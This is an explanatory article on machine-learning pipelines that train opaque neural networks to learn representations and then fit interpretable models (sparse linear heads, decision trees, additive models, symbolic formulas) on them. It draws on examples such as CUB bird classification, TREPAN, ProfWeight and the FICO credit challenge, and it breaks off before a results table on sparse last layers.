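# Training opaque networks to learn representations before fitting interpretable models on them

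## What does it mean to learn a representation first and fit an interpretable model second?

Some machine-learning systems divide a prediction problem between two models. First, a neural network too large for a person to understand learns to turn raw data, such as photographs or hospital records, into a more useful set of numbers. A second model, small enough for a person to follow, then learns to predict the answer from those numbers or from other information that engineers have extracted from the network. Engineers hope to keep most of the network's accuracy while making the final step one that a doctor or an engineer can check. The value of that check depends on what the second model's inputs represent.

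### The parts

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights in every layer until the last layer's output matches the known answers on a set of examples.

A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes for that input. A feature is either one number in that list or a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the numbers. The backbone is the trained network that computes the representation, usually with its weights frozen. The head is the model that turns features, or scores derived from them, into the final prediction.

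Such a network is opaque in the sense that its numbers come without meanings, even though anyone with the file can print every weight and activation. Training adjusts the weights only to make the final answers right, so a given activation need not correspond to any property that people have a word for.

The head, by contrast, comes from a family of models that people can read, and each family allows a reader to do something slightly different:

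- A sparse linear model adds up a few features, each multiplied by a weight. A reader can see how much each feature added to the total or took from it.
- A shallow decision tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions. A reader can follow one case from the top to its answer and state the rule that applied.
- An additive model gives each feature its own curve and sums the results. A reader can plot the curves one at a time.
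- A short formula combines a few variables with ordinary arithmetic. A reader can work it out by hand and see how the answer changes with each variable.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, write an additive model as g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K), where g is a fixed rescaling such as the inverse of the logistic function, β is a constant and each f is a curve for one feature. Plots of these curves show exactly how the model reaches a prediction. But Agarwal and colleagues add in a footnote that linear models, shallow trees and additive models are interpretable only if their features are. That condition is easy to meet when the features are age and blood pressure, but much harder when they are a network's activations.

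### One photograph through the pipeline

In symbols, the pipeline is

y = h(p(f(x)))

where x is the input, f is the backbone, h is the head and y is the prediction. The middle term p is optional. It is a concept projection, a map from the representation to scores for properties with ordinary names, such as "black wings". Without it the head reads the representation directly, and the formula shrinks to y = h(f(x)).

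Researchers often test such pipelines on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to filter and label them. The labels include the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Identifying the species is hard because many sparrows look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers. In 2011, a linear classifier on hand-designed colour and texture measurements named the right species 17.3% of the time when given the true positions of the parts, and 10.3% when the program had to find them itself.

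Most later work on concepts uses a cleaned version of the attributes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the labels noisy because each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and workers differed over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are labelled "black wings", every crow picture gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes shared by at least ten species. The cleaned labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is still labelled "black wings", and males and females of a species get the same labels even where their plumage differs.

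Caltech, which hosts the collection, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, a large set of photographs on which many backbones are first trained. A backbone may therefore have already been trained on some of the test images. Koh and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, so their bird accuracies may be slightly too high.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built a bird model whose f is ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network that they downloaded already trained on CUB. The network's last layer before the output turns a photograph of a crow, for example, into 512 numbers.

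For p, they look for one direction per attribute in this space of 512 numbers. They take photographs with the attribute and others without it, fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and keep the direction c perpendicular to the boundary. The crow's score for the attribute is then ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖², which measures how far its representation extends along that direction. Repeating this for all 112 attributes replaces the 512 unlabeled numbers with one score per attribute.

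The head h computes a weighted sum of the 112 scores for each of the 200 species and predicts the species with the largest sum. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero. As an invented example, suppose the photograph scores 2.0 on "black wings" and −1.0 on "yellow belly", and the weights for "crow" are 0.9 and −0.5. The wings then contribute 1.8 to the crow total, and the lack of a yellow belly contributes 0.5. A reader can check this sum and see that setting the wing score to zero would lower the crow total by 1.8.

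However, the model is readable only from the 112 scores onward. The sum doesn't show whether the "black wings" score responds to wings, to dark plumage anywhere on the bird, or to the kind of background common in photos of crows. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 58.8% accuracy for this pipeline, slightly below the original network's 61.2%.

### Two neighbouring methods

In a two-stage pipeline, the interpretable model makes the decisions itself, which distinguishes the approach from explaining a finished black box after the fact. LIME, a well-known method of the latter kind, takes one prediction of a network and fits a small linear model or tree that imitates the network near that input. The network still makes every decision, and Agarwal and colleagues object that such explanations are often unfaithful to what it computes. In a two-stage pipeline, the small model's arithmetic is the final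 step of the decision, so it shows exactly how that step was computed.

The name "post-hoc concept bottleneck model" blurs this distinction. The method does find its concepts after the backbone is trained, using linear probes, which are small linear models that predict a concept from activations. Koh and colleagues tried such probes on an ordinary bird network and found them wrong about 9% of the time, against about 3% for networks trained to predict the concepts. They also pointed out that even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this second problem by making the probes' scores the only input to the head, so the scores determine the answer, but this doesn't solve the problem of inaccurate probes.

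The other related method is joint training, which fits all the parts in one run. Koh and colleagues compared both ways of building a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then predicts the answer from them alone. The sequential version learns the concepts first and then fits the head. The joint version minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count. The sequential version misidentified the species in 24.3% of CUB images, the joint version in 19.9%, and a network with no concept training in 17.5%.

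The joint version does better because errors in predicting the species can change the concept scores during training. This is also a reason to be somewhat suspicious of it, since a score called "black wings" could come to carry other hints about the species, which researchers call leakage. The usual measure of concept error was 3.1% in the joint version and 3.4% in the sequential one, but it checks only whether each score gives the right yes or no. Fitting the head last keeps species errors from changing the scores, though extra information can still get into them in other ways.

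### Three forms and three questions about faithfulness

Two-stage pipelines come in three forms. In the first, the head takes the network's own features as input, y = h(f(x)). In the second, it takes named concepts, y = h(p(f(x))), as with the crow. In both, the deployed system runs the network on every new input. In the third, engineers use the network to produce a readable model that takes the raw inputs, then discard the network. This leaves y = t(x), where t is a tree, a set of rules or a formula. Engineers usually obtain t by distillation, which means training a second model to reproduce the outputs or internal functions of a first.

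An explanation is faithful if it describes what the system computes. When the head takes raw features as input, its weights faithfully describe the last step, but the features have no names. The statement "Feature 37 added 1.8" is true but doesn't help a birdwatcher. If someone looks at a few photographs and decides that feature 37 means black wings, the explanation becomes useful, but it may no longer be true.

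When the representation consists of named concepts, each score has a label from the start, and that label may be wrong. The head's arithmetic is again exact, but inspecting the head cannot show whether each score tracks the concept it is named after on the data the system will handle.

If the network is discarded and t is a small tree over blood pressure and age, the tree is a complete description of the deployed system. It may still differ from the network it came from. Fidelity measures how closely the outputs of the two match, but high fidelity is not evidence that they work in the same way. Two models can give the same answer on every test photograph while one relies on wings and the other on backgrounds. Such a difference hardly matters for understanding the system if the tree alone makes the decisions, but it matters a great deal if the network still makes them and the tree is only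 used to explain them.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were extracting readable models from neural networks well before deep learning. Baron recounts in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that early studies of internal representations were tied to single domains, and that researchers then sought something more general, such as the rules of an expert system. Thrun presented a method for extracting if-then rules in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. By 1995 the field was large enough for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to publish a *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

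The clearest example from that decade is TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a trained network's classifications. Craven and Shavlik presented it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree runs short of data towards its lower branches, because each split divides the training examples further. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating artificial inputs and having the network classify them; Craven and Shavlik set it to consider at least 1,000 cases before each split. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 examples, accuracy was 84.5% for the network, 81.8% for the extracted tree, and 71.0% for a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data. The extracted tree matched the network's classifications on 94.1% of test cases. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly learned trees on all four datasets in the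 study, although the difference on one was not statistically significant.

TREPAN uses only the network's outputs. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the network's representation provides useful information beyond those outputs. The data covered 398 children in intensive care in Los Angeles with acute respiratory failure, with 109 input values per child. One task was to predict death within 60 days, and 80 of the children died in that period. The other concerned ventilator-free days, a measure of how well patients recover.

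They trained a plain feedforward network, a stacked denoising autoencoder (which first learns to restore deliberately damaged inputs) and an LSTM (a network for sequences). From each network they took its own soft predictions, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the predictions of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fitted on the activations of the top hidden layer. They then trained boosted trees, which are sums of many small trees, to reproduce each set of scores from the raw inputs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

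| Task and network | Network's own prediction | Logistic regression on its features | Trees copying the network | Trees copying the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, feedforward | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.757 | 0.767 |
| Death, autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.746 | 0.738 | 0.779 |
| Death, LSTM | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.756 |
| Ventilator, feedforward | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| Ventilator, autoencoder | 0.721 | 0.782 | 0.719 | 0.782 |
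| Ventilator, LSTM | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.736 | 0.752 |

Fitting the regression on the features helped the autoencoder, made almost no difference to the feedforward network and slightly hurt the LSTM. Only the autoencoder's gain on the ventilator task, 0.061, is larger than the standard deviations across test splits of the two figures being compared, which are both 0.051. The standard deviation reaches 0.084 for some of the other figures. This much variation is unsurprising, because with five-fold splits each test group held roughly 16 deaths. Copying a network did not always work better than training directly on the outcomes. Boosted trees trained directly reached 0.723 for death, below all six copies, but their 0.763 on the ventilator task was higher than three of the six.

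The regression on features was also not the readable part of this design. For the feedforward network and the autoencoder, it weighted 218 unnamed activations, twice the number of raw inputs, and was used only to produce scores for the trees to copy. The trees used named clinical measurements, but there could be up to 100 of them with as many as eight endpoints each, and Che and colleagues concede that such a sum is harder to interpret than one tree. When they used a single tree to copy the scores, its AUC for death fell to between 0.668 and 0.714, still well above the 0.597 of a single tree trained directly on the outcomes.

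## Why can a learned representation make an interpretable model easier to fit?

In the intensive-care study by Che and colleagues, a trained network sometimes helped a simpler model and sometimes made no difference. A network can help in four ways. It can rearrange the data so that a linear rule is enough, and it can learn from unlabelled data so that only a small head needs labels. In both cases, the head takes the network's features as input, so the network stays in the deployed system. A network can also split one huge search for a formula into several small ones, and it can provide cleaner training data than the original records. These two uses help engineers fit a readable model that replaces the network.

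### Straightening the data

A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. XOR is the smallest standard problem that no linear rule can solve. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rule outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. To classify (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To classify (0, 0) and (1, 1) correctly, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so no linear rule classifies more than three of the four points correctly. The rule x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 classifies three correctly, failing only on (1, 1).

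We can now put a hidden layer of two units in front of the rule: h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where relu keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

| x₁, x₂ | Right answer | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The linear rule h₁ − 2h₂ > 0.5 gets all four points right, even though the hidden layer has lost information by giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same values. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) makes the same observation about networks in general. A layer can't contain more information about the input than the layer before it, but it can put that information into a form that a linear model can use.

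Alain and Bengio tested this by fitting a separate linear probe on each layer of trained image networks to predict the image's class. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 88% after the third block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Part of this fall is due to the later probes having more inputs. Each probe received one number per channel, 3 at the input and 2,048 at the end, and a classifier with more inputs usually does better. But the error also fell between blocks with the same number of channels, from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024, so depth itself seems to matter.

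An extreme form of straightening appears when training continues for a long time. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, each with equal numbers of examples per class. They kept training well after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and found four changes in the last layer, which they called neural collapse:

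- The activations for all training images of a class converged on the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), so 200 bird species would sit almost at right angles to one another.
- The final classifier's weights for each class lined up with the average for that class.
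- The network's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest average.

Picking the class with the nearest average is a linear rule. The squared distance from a representation h to a class average μ is ‖h‖² − 2⟨h, μ⟩ + ‖μ‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the choice depends only on the weighted sum ⟨h, μ⟩ and a constant for each class, ‖μ‖². The 2025 paper *Heads collapse, features stay*, one of several later works on the subject, cites proofs that the collapsed arrangement is optimal for standard supervised training objectives.

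Collapse makes the head easy to fit but can remove most of the detail that its explanations could use. If every training photograph of a crow has the same representation, no concept projection can distinguish the crows with spread wings from those with folded wings. Papyan and colleagues describe collapse as a limit that training approaches, so real networks keep some of these differences, but the last layer may be a poor place to look for them.

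Later research has also weakened the idea that deeper is always better. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) still found that layers closer to the output separate the classes more easily. But Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, note that Alain and Bengio studied convolutional networks trained for a single task, while most backbones today are general-purpose transformers. They ran more than 144,000 probes on such models. In the 307-million-parameter vision models, using the best location inside the network instead of the final layer's output raised accuracy by an average of 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model family. They picked the best location using test results, so these gains are upper bounds. That location was usually inside a layer, just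 after its nonlinear function, where the list of numbers is generally longer, so some of the gain may come from the extra length.

The pattern is less consistent in text models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested 25 text models and found that the best layer depends on the task, on how the model was pretrained and on how the researcher combines the vectors for individual words into one. In 42.2% of their classification runs, the best layer was in the first third of the model. In their main comparison, the final layer was best in only 23.5% of cases, although using it lowered performance by an average of just 3 percentage points.

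The final layer is also less reliable when the data change. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025), linear classifiers built on the layer before the penultimate one consistently did better than those built on the penultimate layer when the test data differed from the training data. Odonnat and colleagues found that as they blurred or otherwise corrupted test images more severely, the best layer moved earlier in the network. An engineer who wants a simple head should therefore compare several layers on separate validation data that resemble what the system will face.

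Whether a property is easy to read linearly also depends on how the researcher defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

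This gap would be explained if the model stores whether a stone belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player is. The stone's colour is then the XOR of those two facts, which no linear rule can compute. A researcher who tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

Lee and colleagues add that the main mathematical arguments for linear representations cover only the last layer, and that some properties are represented in other shapes. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a network represents a property linearly should therefore be tested for each property and each layer.

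### A smaller search for formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a dataset. A program combines variables with operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and keeps the combinations that are accurate and simple. The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with the number of variables that the search soon becomes impractical.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, show how a network can shrink this search. In their example, each input is a series of 100 time steps with five measurements at each step, and the output is a single number z. The true relationship is

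z = y², where y = Σⱼ [exp(xⱼ,₃) + cos(2xⱼ,₁)]

The sum runs over the 100 time steps, and xⱼ,₃ is the third measurement at step j. An inner function g turns each time step into a number, and an outer function f squares the sum of these numbers, so z = f(Σⱼ g(xⱼ)).

Suppose the search has to consider 10⁹ candidates each for f and g. The data contain the inputs and z but no values of g, so a program can't evaluate a candidate for g without pairing it with a candidate for f. It therefore has to consider 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ pairs.

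Engineers can train a network with the same structure, using one small network for g and another for f. Once it predicts z well, they can feed any time step into the first small network and record the output, building a table for g alone. They can make another table for f in the same way. They then search for each formula separately, for a total of 10⁹ + 10⁹ = 2 × 10⁹ candidates. At a million candidates per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches about 33 minutes.

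Cranmer and colleagues used a program called eureqa, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the best formulas found so far instead of trying every candidate. The counts therefore show how the problem grows and don't estimate running time, but splitting one large problem into two small ones helps a genetic algorithm too.

The search becomes easier only if the network is given the right structure in advance. If z depended on the order of the time steps, no choice of f and g would fit, because a sum is the same in any order. Even with the right structure, the network need not learn the same g that a person would write down. It could double every value of g and have f divide by four without changing its predictions. This change does little harm, since the search can find the doubled formula just as easily. If g produces a long list of numbers, however, the network can mix them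 together in many ways, and each mixture may need a complicated formula. Cranmer and colleagues therefore penalise the network for using more numbers than it needs.

After finding both formulas, the researchers replaced the two small networks with them and refit the constants to the original data, so that small errors in each part didn't accumulate. The network was then no longer needed. They used this method to recover force laws from simulations of moving particles.

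### Cleaner targets

Real records are noisy. For example, two patients with the same measurements can have different outcomes. A small model fitted directly to the records may use up its few rules fitting this noise. A flexible model trained first can average out some of the noise, and the small model can then learn from the flexible model's predictions.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019) fitted a readable model, a decision tree of depth 4, to noisy observations of a smooth, increasing curve. The tree divides the horizontal axis into at most 16 intervals and predicts a constant in each. Fitted directly to the observations, it followed the noise. They then fitted a flexible "reference model", a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and trained a second tree of the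 same depth to copy it. The second tree followed the true curve much more closely.

With 64 observations, the direct tree averages about four in each of its 16 intervals, which only halves the typical size of the noise. It also sets its boundaries from the noisy observations, so it may split the axis where two unusual values happen to fall. The Gaussian process uses observations on both sides of a boundary to estimate each point. It can also supply predictions at as many inputs as are needed to fit the tree, as the network did for TREPAN.

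Afrabandpey and colleagues choose the interpretable model that minimises the sum of a complexity penalty and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model's predictions. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two normal distributions with means a and b and the same standard deviation σ, it equals (a − b)²/(2σ²), so minimising the divergence is ordinary least squares with the reference model's predictions in place of the observed outcomes.

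They argue for keeping the two steps apart because a preference for short trees comes from the reader and gives no information about how the data arose. Building that preference into the first model can make it describe the data less well. In their experiments on real datasets, the two-step trees were more accurate and more stable than trees fitted with the preference built in, and better reference models produced better trees.

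The reference model's assumptions can affect the tree, though. If the true curve had a sudden jump, a Gaussian process that assumes smoothness could blur it, and a tree fitted to the Gaussian process would reproduce the blur. A tree fitted directly to the data might capture the jump. Any model that predicts well could serve as the reference model, not only a neural network.

Dhurandhar, Luss and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles*, use a network differently. Their method, ProfWeight, keeps the original labels but changes how much each training example counts. It has four steps:

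1. Fit a linear probe on several layers of the trained network.
2. Fit the simple model in the usual way, and keep only the probes that are more accurate than it by a chosen margin.
3. For each training example, average the probabilities that these probes give to the correct label. This average is the example's weight.
4. Fit the simple model again using the weights.

Suppose three probes give the correct label probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for one example, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for another. Averaging these gives the first example a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The first is easy to classify from the network's early layers, while the second is hard even from the later ones. A small tree probably can't classify the second correctly, so its few splits are better used on examples like the first. The average covers several layers because an accurate network's final output gives the correct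 label a probability close to 1 for nearly every example, so using that output alone would give them all about the same weight.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on data from a chip factory. The task was to predict whether a machine had etched too little, too much or an acceptable amount of metal from a wafer, using 5,104 measurements per wafer. They trained on the earliest 70% of the 100,023 wafers and tested on the latest 30%.

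| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.2% |
| Decision tree, fitted as usual | 74.3% |
| Tree trained on the network's outputs (distillation) | 75.6% |
| Tree weighted by the network's final output alone | 77.1% |
| Tree from another extraction method | 77.5% |
| Tree with ProfWeight | 87.3% |

ProfWeight closed about three quarters of the gap between the tree and the network. An engineer at the factory then used the improved tree's most important features to control acid concentrations more tightly, and the number of acceptable wafers rose by 1.3%. The report does not compare this result with an unchanged production line, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

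Distillation barely helped here, even though it also replaces raw labels with a network's predictions. In the same paper's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, distillation made small networks worse. Che and colleagues had more success with it on their hospital data. Cleaner targets can help, but the benefit depends on the dataset and on how engineers use the network.

ProfWeight may also give a low weight to a rare kind of wafer that is correctly labeled, because the probes classify it poorly. Errors on those wafers then count for little when the tree is fitted. They would also barely change average accuracy, so engineers should check the tree on rare cases separately.

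### Fewer labels

Photographs of birds are easy to collect, but someone has to name the species in each one. If engineers can train the backbone on unlabelled photographs, they need labels only for the head, which has far fewer weights to set.

A standard result in learning theory shows why a small head needs fewer labels. Suppose the head must be one of N possible rules, and at least one of these rules is always right. Draw m labelled examples at random from the data that the system will face, and choose any rule that gets all of them right. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no larger than e^(−εm). The probability that any such bad rule gets through is therefore at most N·e^(−εm). To keep this below some small number δ, it is enough to have

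m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For example, suppose a head uses 10 of 512 features, with 16 possible values for each weight and for the threshold. There are N ≈ 5 × 10³³ such rules, so ln N is about 78, and about 810 labels are enough to be 95% sure that the chosen rule is wrong at most 10% of the time. For a network with ten million weights, each with 16 possible values, the same formula gives about 280 million labels. Real networks usually learn from far fewer, so comparing the two numbers exaggerates the reduction in labels, but the guarantee for the head still holds if its assumptions are met.

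The argument assumes that engineers fix the representation without using the labelled examples. Trying several layers is a mild exception, since it only adds more rules to the list. Choosing among 100 layers raises ln N by less than 5, which requires fewer than 50 extra labels. The labelled examples must also be independent and come from the same source as future cases.

The hardest assumption to meet is that one of the N rules is perfect. A larger head makes this more likely but needs more labels. Unlabelled training also doesn't take the head's task into account, so the features it produces may not suit that task. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* reports, for example, that an early form of unlabelled pretraining, based on restricted Boltzmann machines, did not make the classes easier to separate linearly, whereas further training with labels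 quickly did.

Newer methods do much better on some tasks. Odonnat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the frozen features of DINOv2, an image network that learns without labels. With the final layer's output from the 307-million-parameter version, the regression reached 99.6% accuracy on flower photographs and 91.4% on pets. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, it reached only 4.8%, or 10.2% with features from the best location in the network. The researchers note that pretraining collections typically include the flower and pet images, so the high figures partly reflect familiar material. Their experiment compares locations inside networks, so it doesn't measure how many labels pretraining saves. It shows that a logistic regression can work very well on features learned without labels, but that the same features can be almost useless for a different kind of image.

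### When the data already have good columns

All of this assumes that the raw data are hard for a simple model to use, but Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that often they aren't. When data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, she finds little difference in accuracy between deep networks and simple models once the data are sensibly prepared. In her work on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the records and correcting them. If a simple model does just as well on the original columns, learning a representation first adds an opaque network without improving accuracy.

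The best-known test of this claim is a challenge that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, organised in 2018. It provided about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 columns such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Entrants had to predict whether an applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) observed in their entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, that the columns "already come with a good representation", so the algorithm did not need to build one.

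One additive model uses columns on related subjects to produce ten smaller risk scores, and a weighted sum of these gives the final risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues later compared it with other models in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). They tested most of the models twice, once on the original columns and once on yes-or-no questions made from those columns, such as whether an outside risk estimate is below 64.

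| Model | Original columns | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| XGBoost (many trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Neural network, 2 layers (sigmoid) | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, 8 layers (ReLU) | 69.9% | 70.5% |

The accuracies vary by about two percentage points between test groups, so the order of the top four models means little. The paper's authors, who include Rudin, developed the additive model that came first, which is another reason not to make much of its rank. Regardless of the order, the networks were no more accurate than logistic regression.

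*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even smaller model entered in the challenge, with only two rules of three conditions each. It reached 72% accuracy, against about 74% for the best model. It also won first place in a test in which data scientists had to predict the model's output from its explanations. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%.

The table shows that representation still matters for this kind of data. Turning the columns into yes-or-no questions improved logistic regression by 3.2 points, much more than switching from logistic regression to a network did. Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the cut-off points that best separated people who repaid from people who didn't. So the algorithm learned part of the representation, but every feature it produced is a question that a loan applicant can understand.

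Rudin says only that simple models often match complex ones on such data, and in the chip factory the usual simple model didn't. All 5,104 inputs were factory measurements, yet the network beat the ordinary tree by 17 points. Dhurandhar and colleagues didn't report results for an additive model or a carefully prepared logistic regression, so a better simple model may have existed from the start. Their own result suggests that one did, since the tree that scored 87.3% was still a single decision tree. In this case the network may have been useful mainly for finding a good readable model, and it wouldn't need to stay in the system after that.

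The stronger reply to Rudin is that some data has no meaningful columns. The brightness of one pixel is easy to describe, but the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in another. A single value in a sound recording or position in a sequence has the same problem. On the bird photographs, the network that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used was more than three times as accurate as the linear classifier fitted to hand-designed measurements. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, but argues that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. A learned first stage therefore has a clear purpose for images, sound and sequences, but for a table with good columns, engineers should try a simple model first and add a network only if it gives a real improvement.

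### Easy to use but hard to understand

None of these four mechanisms requires the features to mean anything to a person. In the XOR example, the hidden units have simple descriptions. h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1, and h₂ is 1 only when both are. If we replace them with the mixtures u₁ = 3h₁ − 5h₂ and u₂ = 2h₁ − 3h₂, then when neither, one or both of the inputs are 1, u₁ equals 0, 3 and 1, and u₂ equals 0, 2 and 1. These numbers have no natural description, but u₁ − u₂ equals h₁ − 2h₂, so the rule u₁ − u₂ > 0.5 classifies every point correctly. A linear head works equally well on either pair, and nothing in ordinary training favors the pair that a person could describe.

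A network can produce useful features without any training. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits while all its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through these layers, although neither a person nor a training process had given any of the features a meaning.

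## How is a sparse linear model or a decision tree fitted on a network's own features?

The simplest two-stage pipeline keeps a trained network in the deployed system and replaces only its last layer. The network's features have no names, so researchers make each prediction depend on as few of them as they can, then try to find out what those few respond to.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is already a linear model. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features for each photograph, then scores each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories with a weighted sum of all the features. That makes about two million weights, far too many to read. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) freeze the rest of the network and refit this layer so that most of its weights are exactly zero.

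They first run the training examples through the network, record the features, and rescale each one to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise a feature with small values would need a large weight to have the same effect, and would pay a larger penalty for it. They then fit the weights with the elastic net, a standard statistical method. When the answer is a single number, it minimises

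(1/2N) Σᵢ (β₀ + xᵢ·β − yᵢ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² ]

The first part measures the squared error over N training examples, where xᵢ lists the features of example i, yᵢ is its correct answer and β₀ is a constant. The second part is a penalty on the weights β. The parameter λ sets the penalty's strength, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute sizes of the weights and their squares. For classification, Wong and colleagues replace the squared error with the logistic regression loss and give each class its own weights.

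The absolute sizes produce the zeros. Take a single rescaled feature, and let c be the average of xᵢyᵢ, which measures how closely the feature and the answer move together. If c is greater than λα, the best weight is

β = (c − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

and if c lies between −λα and λα, the best weight is 0. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.99, the cut-off λα is 0.198. A feature with c = 0.30 gets a weight of about 0.10, while one with c = 0.15 gets none. A penalty on squares alone would shrink both weights but leave both above zero. With many features, each one has to pass the same test on the part of the answer that the others don't explain.

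When two features are nearly identical, the penalty on absolute weights is the same whether one feature has all the weight or the two share it, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. The penalty on squared weights is smaller when they share it, so similar features tend to enter the model together.

### How many features to keep

A large enough λ leaves no features in the model. Wong and colleagues start with λ that large and lower it through 100 values, to a thousandth of where it began. Statisticians call the resulting series of models the regularization path. The features that enter early are roughly those that help accuracy most. The researchers wrote a solver for this purpose, and it computed the whole path for ImageNet in about six hours.

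To pick one model from the path, they set aside 10% of the training data and take the sparsest model whose accuracy on those examples is within 5% of the best. The 5% limit is only an illustration, and an engineer could choose a stricter one.

On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class are enough for accuracy close to the original network's. Fewer than ten are enough to detect toxic comments with BERT, a text network. Wong and colleagues also checked whether the features with the largest weights account for the predictions, by keeping only the top ten for each image class, or the top five for text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Developers trained the "robust" network on images altered to fool it.

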